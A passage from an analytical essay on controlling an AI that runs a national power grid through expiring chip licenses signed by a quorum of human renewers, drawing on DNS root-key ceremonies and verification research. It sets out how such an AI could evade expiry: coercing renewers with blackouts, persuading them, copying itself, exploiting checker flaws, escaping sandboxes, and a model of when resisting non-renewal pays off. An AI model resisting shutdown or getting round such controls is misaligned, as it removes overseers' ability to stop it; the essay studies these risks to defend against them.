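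| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.27% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% | 0.04% | 79% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00001% | 15% | 0.0006% | over 99.9% |

If five of the seven keyholders must approve each renewal, the chance of a wrongful renewal is about six in a million per round, but the grid would probably lose its controller by accident during the five years. Requiring only four cuts the chance of an accidental lapse to 15 percent but makes a wrongful renewal about 30 times more likely.

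The last column assumes that the renewers get one attempt each month. If they meet ten days before the licenses run out and can try again a week later, and attendance at the two meetings is independent, a 5-of-7 quorum fails both times in 0.07 percent of months. The chance of an accidental lapse over five years then falls from 79 percent to about 4 percent. A second attempt at most doubles the chance of a wrongful renewal, which would still be well below the figure for a 4-of-7 quorum. Keeping the quorum high and starting early is therefore better than lowering the quorum.

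### One system can reach all seven

The table's low figures for wrongful renewal depend on the renewers failing independently, but all seven would be dealing with the same AI and hearing about the same blackouts.

Suppose that in one month out of 100 the AI has an unusually strong argument or threat, and that each renewer then has a 60 percent chance of giving in. A renewer's average chance of being compromised rises only from 5 percent to about 5.6 percent. But with a 5-of-7 quorum, the chance of a wrongful renewal rises about 700-fold, to 0.42 percent per monthly round, or about 22 percent over five years. With a 6-of-7 quorum, the five-year chance would still be 9 percent.

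The persuasive ability that this example assumes has some experimental support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

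Hackenburg and colleagues compared how persuasive the AI and people were across 49 political, demographic and psychological subgroups, and the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them. Appointing seven renewers from different backgrounds may therefore do little to make their failures independent. Participants also couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

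Unlike people moving a slider in a paid online survey, renewers signing a license would have a professional duty, colleagues to consult and time to check what they had been told. The study tested real behaviour only once, by having participants decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, and the AI raised over three times as much as professional canvassers. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for the grid, because a renewer has to stay persuaded only until the signing, and the AI could make its case again every month.

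When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it no longer did better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The renewers could impose a similar limit by accepting only a short written report from the AI, having their staff check it before the meeting, and refusing private conversations with the AI. Even with these limits, the AI might be as persuasive as a champion debater.

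Limiting what an AI can say to the people who vote on its renewal would not stop it from coercing them. An AI that runs the power grid could let a few cities lose power in the week of the vote as an implied threat. A control program that can take over the grid at short notice would weaken that threat more than any rule about messages.

### A quorum that meets every three months

The internet already depends on a quorum that meets regularly to renew digital signatures. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and the list at its top is called the root zone. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers. The company Verisign signs the root zone every day using working keys, which are certified with a master key called the key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the master key through its affiliate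 PTI, which carries out the IANA functions.

Four times a year, ICANN brings people to one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California, for a signing ceremony. It streams the event online. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets these rules:

- Three of seven "crypto officers", none of them from ICANN, PTI or Verisign, must be present with their credentials to activate the device that holds the key.
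- Seven other outsiders hold shares of a second key, which decrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild it, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share.
- No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future.

The device contains the whole signing key and the officers only unlock it, so this is not a threshold signature, although the 5-of-7 backup does use secret sharing. The arrangement still lapses by default. If no ceremony takes place, the signatures expire and computers that check them start to reject the answers they receive.

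That nearly happened in 2020. The officers live in different countries so that they cannot easily collude, and the pandemic stopped them from travelling. Slides by IANA (2020) called this dispersal "your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat. In ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), the board warned that without a ceremony, names would stop resolving in many places from July. It approved four options in order of preference:

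1. Hold the April ceremony in Virginia as planned.
2. Hold it on a different date with the three officers who lived in the United States.
3. Hold it in California with local staff and no officers in the room.
4. Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to turn off the checks.

ICANN used the third option. According to an account published by Kühne, four representatives passed their credentials to IANA staff and followed the ceremony remotely. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that seven people were in the room on April 23. They produced signatures to cover nine months instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

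### What stockpiling does to expiry

The April ceremony covered the last two quarters of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). If it had covered only the third quarter, as normal, the last signature would have expired about five months after the ceremony. Signing for all three quarters extended that to about 11 months. If the outside representatives had lost confidence in ICANN in May 2020 and refused to take part in any more ceremonies, the root zone would still have had valid signatures until the following spring.

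Storing licenses in advance would have a similar effect on the grid. If every chip had one 30-day license in use and eight more in storage, the AI could run for about 270 days after the last signing. This would keep the country's electricity on if a pandemic prevented new signings, but it would also let the AI keep running after the signers decided not to renew its mandate.

Where the stockpile is kept matters. ICANN kept the later signatures from the nine-month set in secure storage and released them to Verisign on the normal schedule. Pavez (2020), then ICANN's cryptographic key manager, recorded the transfer of the last set on November 16. If someone outside the AI's reach held the grid's advance licenses and released one a month, the AI could never have more than about a month's worth. The custodian could also destroy the rest as soon as the renewers decided to stop.

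If a quorum of five signs a stockpile of licenses in advance and leaves it with one custodian, that custodian can extend the mandate for months, until the stockpile runs out, without asking anyone. The designers could avoid this by encrypting the licenses and splitting the decryption key among several custodians, two or three of whom would have to agree each month. The licenses would need fixed start and end dates, since nobody can sign in advance for a nonce that a chip has not yet produced.

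The root zone's rules also differ from the grid's needs in how they treat an officer who doesn't come. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to find another date if they can, and otherwise to film themselves drilling open the safe deposit boxes that hold the officers' credentials. Staff had already drilled the boxes of two representatives who resigned, according to the 2020 slides. This is sensible for the root zone, where hardly anyone wants the signatures to stop and the officers are there to prevent secret misuse of the key. For an AI's mandate, the renewers must be able to block renewal by refusing to take part. If the operators may drill the boxes whenever too few renewers appear, the renewers can witness a renewal but can't prevent it.

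### Losing the signing key

A 5-of-7 quorum can also lose the key permanently, if three shares are lost. If each renewer had a 10 percent chance of permanently losing a share over the five years, and nobody replaced lost shares, the chance of losing the key would be 2.6 percent. Any five renewers who still have their shares can replace a lost one. If the renewers checked their shares every year, as the root zone's share holders do, and replaced any that were missing, the key would be lost only if three shares disappeared within the same year, and the probability would fall to about 0.15 percent.

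Under the root zone's procedures, if every device holding the key fails, the share holders can decrypt a backup and load the key into a new device. If there is no backup, or if someone has stolen the key, the staff create a new key and publish its public half for the world's computers to install.

Getting computers to trust a new key can take a long time. The DNS root zone's most recent replacement key first appeared in January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, and took over signing 21 months later, in October 2026. Computers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it. ICANN said that before the switch, more than 95 percent of the computers that reported their status had adopted the new key. The switch went ahead on schedule, although ICANN received reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*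 (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

If the key were lost on the grid, there would be at most 30 days to install a new one. With Petrie's embedded design, nobody could install a new one. The designers could build in a second public key from the start and give shares of the matching private key to a separate group, to be used only if the first key is lost. But that group, or anyone who compromised it, could then also extend the mandate.

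Someone who steals the signing key can keep the chips running after the renewers have stopped signing. Only putting a new public key in the chips stops the thief.

### An expiry that nobody wanted

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a security certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile operator. The software, which managed customers' connections, stopped working. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, found in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. It also affected SoftBank customers in Japan, the London transport authority's timetable service and some hospital trusts, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

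The O2 outage is good evidence that lapse by default doesn't need anyone's consent. Nobody at O2 or Ericsson chose to switch off the network, and both companies wanted it back. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but it took about 12 hours to find a fix and 17 to restore the first data services.

The outage also shows how an expiry can be overcome. O2 and Ericsson could repair the software because they fully controlled it. The grid's license check has to be somewhere the AI and its operators can't change it, or the same kind of repair would extend the mandate.

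Ericsson's developers had built the expired certificate into the program, and nobody had warned O2 of the risk. Ofcom concluded that O2 could not reasonably have prevented the failure, but it began asking all providers how they manage certificate expiry. The grid's operators would need a list of everything in the system that can expire, including parts bought from suppliers, so that nothing lapses unless the renewers intend it. They would also need to test what happens when each item expires.

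### Signing out of habit

After an outage like O2's, people tend to make sure that renewal never fails again. They automate it, store more licenses in advance and treat a late signature as an emergency. These steps are individually reasonable, but together they can turn renewal into a formality. In 2020, ICANN's board discussed how to hold its key-signing ceremony and what would break without one, and treated stopping as the last resort. If the grid cannot run without the AI, the people who renew its mandate will be in the same position every month, and their vote will be a weak check because they can only approve.

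The simplest remedy is to make a lapse bearable. The minimal control program gives the renewers something to fall back on, but they will rely on it only if they have seen it work. Every three months, the operators could let the licenses on a tenth of the chips run out and run part of the grid without the AI for a day. By the end of the mandate they would have run about 20 tests, which would also show the renewers whether the chips stop when their licenses expire.

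Designers can also separate the monthly signature from the decision behind it. Parliament might vote once a year on whether the AI should continue, after a hearing at which someone is assigned to argue against renewal. The renewers would sign each month only while a vote to continue was in force. It is easier to consider the question carefully once a year than 60 months in a row, and the renewers could still stop the AI between votes by withholding a signature if something went wrong.

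### Whoever controls renewal controls the computing

Renewers can shut an AI down by refusing to renew its mandate. With a quorum of k out of n, any n − k + 1 renewers can block a renewal. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so the designers can't make it harder to renew without making it easier to block. The controller of the national grid needs five of its seven renewers, so any three could threaten to shut it down unless the government gave them what they wanted.

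The objection is more serious when licensing applies to chips that other people own. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had such "backdoors". Days later, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

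NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against building any off-switch into a chip. Hospitals, air traffic systems and self-driving cars use the company's chips, and the post argues that a switch that could disable those chips would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares buying such a chip to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

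His historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, a project of the US National Security Agency. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could access them through a system of stored keys. Researchers found flaws that could let people tamper with the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its customers, but its point about single points of failure is sound, and a stolen license key would be one. The Clipper comparison is weaker. Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, possibly without the owner noticing, whereas the owner of a licensed chip would notice at once if someone stopped it. Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, but the government in the grid case chooses the licenses for its own chips. In both schemes, though, an outsider holds a key to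 equipment that someone else depends on. A country buying licensed chips from abroad would have to trust the foreign renewers for as long as it used the chips.

Supporters of licensing can offer three replies. One is to share control among countries using layered secret sharing. Three countries could each hold one share of the key, with any two able to renew. Each country could then divide its share among several of its own institutions. No country could keep the chips running or stop them by itself. Two could still act against the third, and a government that expected to be outvoted would have good reason to buy its chips elsewhere.

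Another reply is to publish the design, so that independent engineers could confirm that the license check can only stop the chip and cannot read its data. This answers the complaint about secret controls and fits Nvidia's call for independent validation. But publishing the design doesn't change who can withhold licenses, and someone still has to inspect finished chips to see whether they match it.

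The third is to use separate keys for separate batches, as Petrie suggested for limiting the damage from theft. This spreads power only if different people hold the keys. For ten batches of 10,000 chips each, that would take 70 renewers instead of seven. With ten independent 5-of-7 groups and one attempt each, there would be a 23 percent chance each month that at least one batch lapsed by accident, but almost no chance that all ten did. However, the AI would need to win over only one of the ten groups to keep 10,000 chips.

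None of these arrangements helps if one person can appoint and dismiss the renewers. A prime minister who can replace five of the seven in a month effectively controls the key, even though it is split into shares. The grid's designers could have parliament, the courts, the energy regulator and the opposition each choose some of the renewers for staggered terms. They could also make the chips' security components reject any change of public key that the current quorum has not signed. A government could still put pressure on the sitting renewers, but it would need to sway several people appointed by others.

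## Does expiry stay independent of the AI's goals?

Engineers combine timers, licenses and a quorum of renewers so that an AI's powers will end whatever the AI wants. For the grid, the claim that they will end rests on five premises:

1. The AI needs the licensed chips to act after its mandate ends.
2. The chips work only with a fresh license.
3. Only the renewers can issue a license.
4. During its mandate, the AI cannot make any of these three statements false.
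5. The renewers can refuse to renew.

If all five premises are true, the mandate lapses regardless of the AI's goals, unless the renewers choose to extend it. This conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. If each premise independently had a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.

The fourth premise covers the chips, the licenses and the signing key for the whole five years, but not the renewers' ability to refuse renewal. An AI could win the renewers over or become indispensable without tampering with a chip or a key. Designers could add the renewers' freedom to the list of things the AI cannot change, but that would be a claim about how people respond to pressure, which no circuit can enforce.

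### What could carry on without the chips

A copy of the model on other machines wouldn't need the grid's chips, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. Much smaller pieces of software could also carry on the AI's work. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. One premise in this reconstruction is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, so guarantees about its properties cannot last. On the grid, such a part might be a scheduled task on a supplier's server or a script in a substation.

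Agents often start other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that stopping an agent may require stopping all its sub-agents. Sub-agents on the licensed chips would stop along with the AI, but any on rented computers would keep running.

The government can deal with some of this by having its systems give any account, task or sub-agent the AI creates on them an end date no later than the AI's own. The AI's software must not be able to change this rule, and the rule doesn't cover computers that the government doesn't control.

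A successor is harder to deal with. Suppose the AI advises the government to buy a newer model and helps train that model on five years of the AI's own decisions. The new model gets its own mandate and licenses, and it runs the grid much as the old one did. The old AI's policies have then outlived its term, even though every chip worked within its license. People and institutions can also carry those policies past the AI's term, as when a contractor keeps working under a 20-year agreement that the AI negotiated.

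Human office-holders also leave laws, contracts and chosen successors behind, and their terms still end. The first premise is therefore defensible if it means that the AI makes no new decisions, because once its chips have stopped, it can't respond to events unless a copy runs elsewhere. The premise is false if it means that the AI's earlier decisions stop having effects. To limit those effects, the government could require human approval for any contract that outlasts the mandate, and have people who don't rely on the AI's advice choose its successor.

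### Machines and messages outside the scheme

The second premise covers only chips that check licenses, and much of the world's computing power comes from chips that don't. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also proposes licensing computation in small amounts, but he acknowledges that limits on computing may not stay useful for long if better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a task needs.

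The grid's second defence is that its control computers require valid credentials, which a copy of the AI on unlicensed chips would lack. The AI's mandate over the grid would end even though the AI was still running. But this wouldn't stop the copy from doing other things, such as trading, hacking or persuading people to give it new credentials.

The third premise is that only the renewers can issue a license. But a chip runs on any message that its checker accepts, so a flaw in the checker could let the AI keep running without the renewers' key. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes recent flaws in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Lean's developers fixed one flaw that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later fixed three more that were found when AI systems attacked Lean. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these three into two ways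 of "proving" a false statement.

A license check is much simpler than a proof checker, so developers have a better chance of getting it right, but the AI will have five years to look for mistakes.

### A mandate that reaches its own limits

The AI's mandate partly determines whether it can interfere with the chips, the licenses or the signing key. A grid controller might reasonably buy replacement hardware, choose maintenance contractors and manage access to the data centres, but any of these powers could also help it bypass the licenses. A wider mandate could make hacking unnecessary. An AI that ran the chip factories could omit the license check, and one that directed the security services could threaten the renewers or leave them unprotected.

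Designers can also overlook a route. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in an isolated test environment that it had tested and validated. Kang and Kim recount that the agents got out through the package registry, which supplied software and was the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor can contain a program only if every way out passes through it. Designers can check this if they can list all the ways out, but otherwise they are assuming that it also holds for routes they haven't thought of.

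Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provably safe AI, similarly warns in an online comment that a weakness in one part of a system can spread to others. The designers should therefore list everything the expiry depends on, including the chip supplier, the people who sign firmware, the data centre guards and the bodies that appoint the renewers. For each power in the mandate, they can ask whether its holder could make licenses unnecessary, forge them or coerce the people who sign them. Any power that would allow this should go to people, or to a separate system with different renewers.

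This makes the fourth premise more plausible, but it also makes the AI less useful. Someone else has to buy its chips and guard its buildings, and a government that wants one AI to coordinate everything can't also have a reliable expiry.

### When nobody can afford to refuse

Renewers may have the legal right to refuse renewal but be unable to use it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be impractical if doing so would cause serious economic loss. Aguirre also warns that deployed systems are extremely difficult to roll back.

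Laws on stopping AI mostly address who has the authority to do it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines who can halt an AI system under forty legal instruments and finds that some, including Utah's AI Policy Act, have no halting provision. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stop them. These obligations apply to many such systems from December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). But even an official with the power to stop an AI would hesitate to use it if there were no other way to run the grid.

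Dependence can also lead renewers to keep extending the AI's mandate when they should let it expire. Suppose they have lost confidence in the AI and expect each further month to do one unit of harm, while a handover to people would do 20 units once. With 40 months left, they should hand over now, because continuing would do 40 units in total. But if they compare only the coming month with the handover, they weigh one unit against 20 and renew. They face the same comparison a month later, when the handover may be more harmful if experienced dispatchers are retiring.

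To keep refusal possible, the mandate could limit how difficult a handover becomes, for example by requiring that human dispatchers and the minimal control program be able to take over within an hour at any time. The operators would test this in their quarterly trials without the AI. If a trial failed, the AI would have to return some of its tasks to people until a trial succeeded. The government would lose some efficiency, but the renewers would know before each vote how disruptive a refusal would be.

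### Three mandates compared

The same licenses protect some mandates much better than others. Suppose three AI systems have five-year mandates and identical 30-day licenses. One advises ministers on energy policy, another runs the power grid, and the third supervises the production of AI chips, including the ones that will replace its own.

| Premise | Adviser | Grid controller | Chip supervisor |
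|---|---|---|---|
| Acting later requires licensed chips | Fails if officials keep following its plans | Holds for new decisions, if no copy runs elsewhere | Holds for new decisions, if no copy runs elsewhere |
| The chips require a fresh license | Holds | Holds | May fail for chips made under its supervision |
| Only the renewers can issue licenses | Holds | Holds if the checker is sound | May fail if it can alter the checker |
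| The AI cannot change these facts | Holds if it has no influence over chips or keys | Holds if others buy and guard the chips | Fails |
| The renewers can refuse | Holds unless it persuades them | Fails as dependence grows | Holds unless a chip shortage would be ruinous |

The adviser has the weakest powers, since it cannot open a breaker or spend money, but its influence is the hardest to end. When its chips stop, the ministry still has its ten-year energy plan, and officials who don't fully understand the plan may keep following it. People can defer to computers even when they are free to disagree. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians who used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. The study attributed 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. A ministry that made a similar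 mistake might take years to discover it.

The government could also make the AI's recommendations expire. An open-ended policy that the AI proposed would lapse after a year unless officials adopted it again and gave their own reasons. This would work for operating rules and spending priorities, but not for a power station that takes ten years to build.

The grid controller can make refusing renewal ruinous by doing its job well. Suppose it balances supply and demand so precisely that the country needs little spare generating capacity, and the government closes the spare power stations to save money. Three years later, the government learns that the minimal control program can't run the grid without them. An AI that wanted to stay in charge might have recommended the same closures, so the renewers can't infer its goals from the recommendation. They can check whether the minimal control program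 would still work before anyone closes a power station.

The chip supervisor can undermine its own expiry more directly. If the operators replace a fifth of its chips each year, after five years it runs entirely on chips made under its supervision. It might change the master design so that the license check appears to work but doesn't stop the chip. Taking sample chips apart would help only if the inspectors and their instruments were independent of the AI. The chips that enforce an AI's expiry should therefore come from a factory in which it has no role. Having another AI supervise that factory would help only if the two had no way to cooperate, because each might benefit from weakening the other's limits.

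### The case for physical guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the strongest case that hardware can constrain an AI even if it is hostile and far more intelligent than people. They propose "provably compliant hardware", meaning devices mathematically proven to meet a precise specification. Such a device checks that each action complies with its rules before taking it. A processor of this kind would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. The rules would not depend on the threat of punishment, they write, because "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract."

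They argue that a short program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence. Their example of a checker has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its safety proof, as long as it didn't write the checker. However intelligent or hostile the AI was, it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement. Applied to the grid, this would support the premises about the chips, the licenses and the AI's inability to change them.

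Tegmark and Omohundro do describe a system that stops unless someone reauthorizes it, but only in a few sentences. In a closing list of ideas that they think are worth developing, they include three related ones:

- "Mortal AI" has a built-in expiration date, which the hardware enforces with its own clock.
- "Throttled AI" runs on chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. They credit this idea to Anthony Aguirre.
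- An "AI kill switch" uses tokens that expire soon after issue, so the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by halting the supply.

Despite its name, the last of these makes the AI's mandate lapse by default, because nobody has to send a stop signal. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it to breeding bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory. They don't say how long a token should last, how to prevent hoarding or who should hold the issuing key. They also warn that AI systems may persuade, bribe or blackmail people, which makes small groups with great power targets. The grid's seven renewers are such a group. Hardware can check that five of them signed, but not whether they signed freely or understood what they were signing.

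The hardware is also unfinished. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably compliant hardware, formal models of tamper detection and chips that are easier to inspect among the unsolved problems. They cite an attack in which a hidden component stores a little charge each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a backdoor. They suggest provably protected manufacturing as a defence. That would rule out letting an AI supervise the production of its own chips unless a proof covered the factory too.

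Kang and Kim also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. In principle, someone could check every state, but a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, and they note that nobody could examine them all for a machine with billions of bits. A large system might be safe even though the only proof is too long for anyone to find. A 30-day counter is far easier to check because its 2,592,000 seconds fit in 22 bits, and an ordinary computer could check all 4.2 million possible values. This is a reason to put the guarantee in the smallest possible component.

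Even a perfect checker wouldn't make licenses provably impossible to forge. Nobody has proved that forging a standard digital signature is hard, although decades of failed attempts suggest that it is. Designers could avoid this assumption by storing 61 random 128-bit secrets in each chip and having each license reveal the next one. An AI that knew nothing about a secret would have one chance in 2^128 of guessing it on each try, whatever its mathematical ability. But a hardware flaw might then expose the secrets.

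### What a proof about a timer leaves out

Kang and Kim explain that no single procedure can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. Some critics of containment nevertheless claim that mathematics rules it out. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, addresses a paper's argument, based on the theory of computation, that nobody can ensure a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. Popular accounts overstated the result by treating the paper as a refutation of safe AI design, which would also have undermined the established field of formal verification.

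The license timer shows how such a proof works. Let L be the length of a license in seconds, c the seconds left on the chip's counter, and e the seconds since the chip last accepted a license. The proof shows that at every moment, either the chip is off or c + e = L, with c greater than zero:

1. Before its first license, the chip is off.
2. When the chip accepts a license, c becomes L and e becomes 0, so they add up to L.
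3. Each second, c falls by one and e rises by one, so the sum stays the same. If c reaches zero, the chip switches off.
4. Any other message leaves both numbers unchanged.

While the chip is running, e is therefore always less than L, so the chip can't run for longer than one license period after it last accepted a license. Unlike a test, which covers only the messages the testers try, the proof covers every message the AI could send in five years, and no one has to examine them.

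The proof assumes that the chip's oscillator ticks at the right rate and that its switch cuts the power. It has to assume this because it represents one second as a step of the counter and "off" as a value in a formula. Kang and Kim list four things that can still go wrong after someone proves a system safe: the proof checker may have a flaw, the underlying logic may be inconsistent, the definition of safety may miss something important, or the proven model may not match the machine in use.

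The main problem for expiry is the mismatch between the formal model and the physical machine. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers safety guarantees that don't depend on an AI's alignment, by verifying a boundary through which all its actions must pass. But its theorem excludes timing and hardware faults, a standard limitation of formal verification. A proof can still establish a lot about many kinds of software, but an expiring license depends on timing and hardware working correctly.

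Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises this objection to Tegmark and Omohundro. His example is the software that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its own bugs wouldn't make it fail, but that didn't prove the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the failure risk on Mars missions, so the other 80 percent would remain even with perfect software. Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems need intensive and continuous inspection.

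*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that is related to Tegmark and Omohundro's approach but more cautious. It checks an AI's outputs against a model of the world and a safety specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out what could go wrong and why.

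A reply to both critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. The grid's designers don't need to know precisely how fast each oscillator runs, only that none is more than one percent slow. The reply also suggests using cryptography to link a proof to a particular device, but accepts that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

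The reply also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup when observations don't fit the model. A critic quoted in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but not a reason to give up the proof, because designers can use the proof to rule out some failures and a second timer to handle the rest.

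For the grid, the critics are right that "physically impossible" is too strong. It is more accurate to say that the chips will stop unless a specific assumption fails, such as the limit on the oscillator's error. People can test that assumption on sample chips without knowing what the AI wants. This claim is also easier to defend than a promise that an AI will never cause harm, because it is much narrower. But it doesn't cover the renewers or the ministers. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a reliable model of human psychology, and the post concedes that its approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do.

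### How a known end date changes behaviour

Even if the chips are certain to stop on time, the AI's goals affect what it does before then. An AI that values continuing has a reason to act while it still has its powers. It might try to copy itself, pressure the renewers or make a handover harder. None of this violates independence, which concerns only when the chips stop.

A simple model shows how the incentive changes. Suppose the AI cares only about how many months it runs. It has R months left and hopes for a further term of V months. If it behaves, it has a probability p of getting that term. If it tries to secure the extra term by illegitimate means and succeeds, it gets all R + V months. If it fails, people shut it down at once and it gets none. With q as its chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile if

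q(R + V) > R + pV

so the chance of success has to exceed (R + pV) / (R + V). For an extra term of 60 months, the required chances are:

| Time left | 90% chance of renewal | 50% chance of renewal | No chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 12 months | 92% | 58% | 17% |
| 1 month | 90% | 51% | 1.6% |

An AI that expects renewal has a lot to lose by misbehaving, but once it knows it won't get another term, it has less to lose every month. Near the end, even a very small chance of success is enough to make misbehaving worthwhile. The most dangerous period is therefore between the decision not to renew and when the chips stop.

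Real AI systems may not have such a simple goal, or any wish to keep running. But in Anthropic's tests with fictional scenarios, some models took harmful actions when they faced replacement. An AI could also have a reason to prevent the handover without valuing its own survival, if it wants the lights to stay on in the sixth year and thinks human dispatchers will do worse.

An AI that doesn't care about anything after the deadline creates the opposite problem. If its developers trained it only to prevent blackouts during its mandate, it might postpone repairs so that the failures happen after the mandate ends. Its operators would see excellent results until then. They could reduce this risk by having independent engineers inspect the equipment throughout the mandate and by choosing the maintenance schedule themselves.

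**Short terms** give the AI less time to act after it learns that it won't continue. If the renewers decide on day 20 of a 30-day license, and the chips store no further licenses, the AI has ten days left. With a single five-year license, it might have years. But with 30-day licenses, the AI never has more than a month guaranteed, so its incentive to behave always depends on its prospects of renewal. In the table, that makes little difference if renewal is likely (90 percent instead of 95), but a large difference if the AI already expects a refusal.

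Dalrymple and colleagues, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, also suggest deploying an AI for a finite period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Verifying the AI for a shorter period is easier, but it leaves less time to verify it for the next one.

Aviation offers a precedent for requiring proof from those who want to continue. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in developing aircraft systems. Under this standard, approval lapses by default, and the applicant has to show that it is still valid. The paper proposes that AI governance documents also expire after a fixed time or when certain events occur, and that they name the person responsible for reviewing them. For the grid, a major change to the model or a failed trial of the backup could end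 a license early. But such triggers give the AI a reason to hide the event, so people or independent instruments have to detect it.

**Narrow mandates** reduce the AI's chance of success. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, breaks a mandate into a finite list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, restricts how the agent may use it, and can set a quota, such as a maximum total payment while the mandate is valid. It also specifies whether the action is automatic, needs a person's confirmation, or is forbidden. The grid's AI might adjust power stations automatically, need confirmation to buy equipment, and have no access to security contracts. The rules are deliberately simple enough for people to understand each decision. However, a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody intended, such as many small purchases that leave the grid dependent on one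 supplier.

**Limits on irreversible acts** stop the AI from using its term to determine what happens after its mandate expires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. Before the advanced controller acts, a checker looks a short way ahead and checks whether the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If not, the simpler controller takes over. This arrangement requires proof only that the system remains recoverable, not that the advanced controller is safe in general.

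This works well for fast decisions, such as how much power to send through a line. Closing a power station or signing a long contract can remove the fallback months later, too far ahead for the checker to detect, so people should approve those actions separately.

The designers could also reduce the AI's powers in stages as the deadline approaches. Six months before, it might lose the power to propose long contracts. Three months before, people could take over maintenance planning. In the last month, the AI might only balance supply and demand, and human dispatchers could override it. The AI would then be least able to resist just before the deadline, when it had the least to lose, and the dispatchers would already be doing most of the work when the chips stopped.
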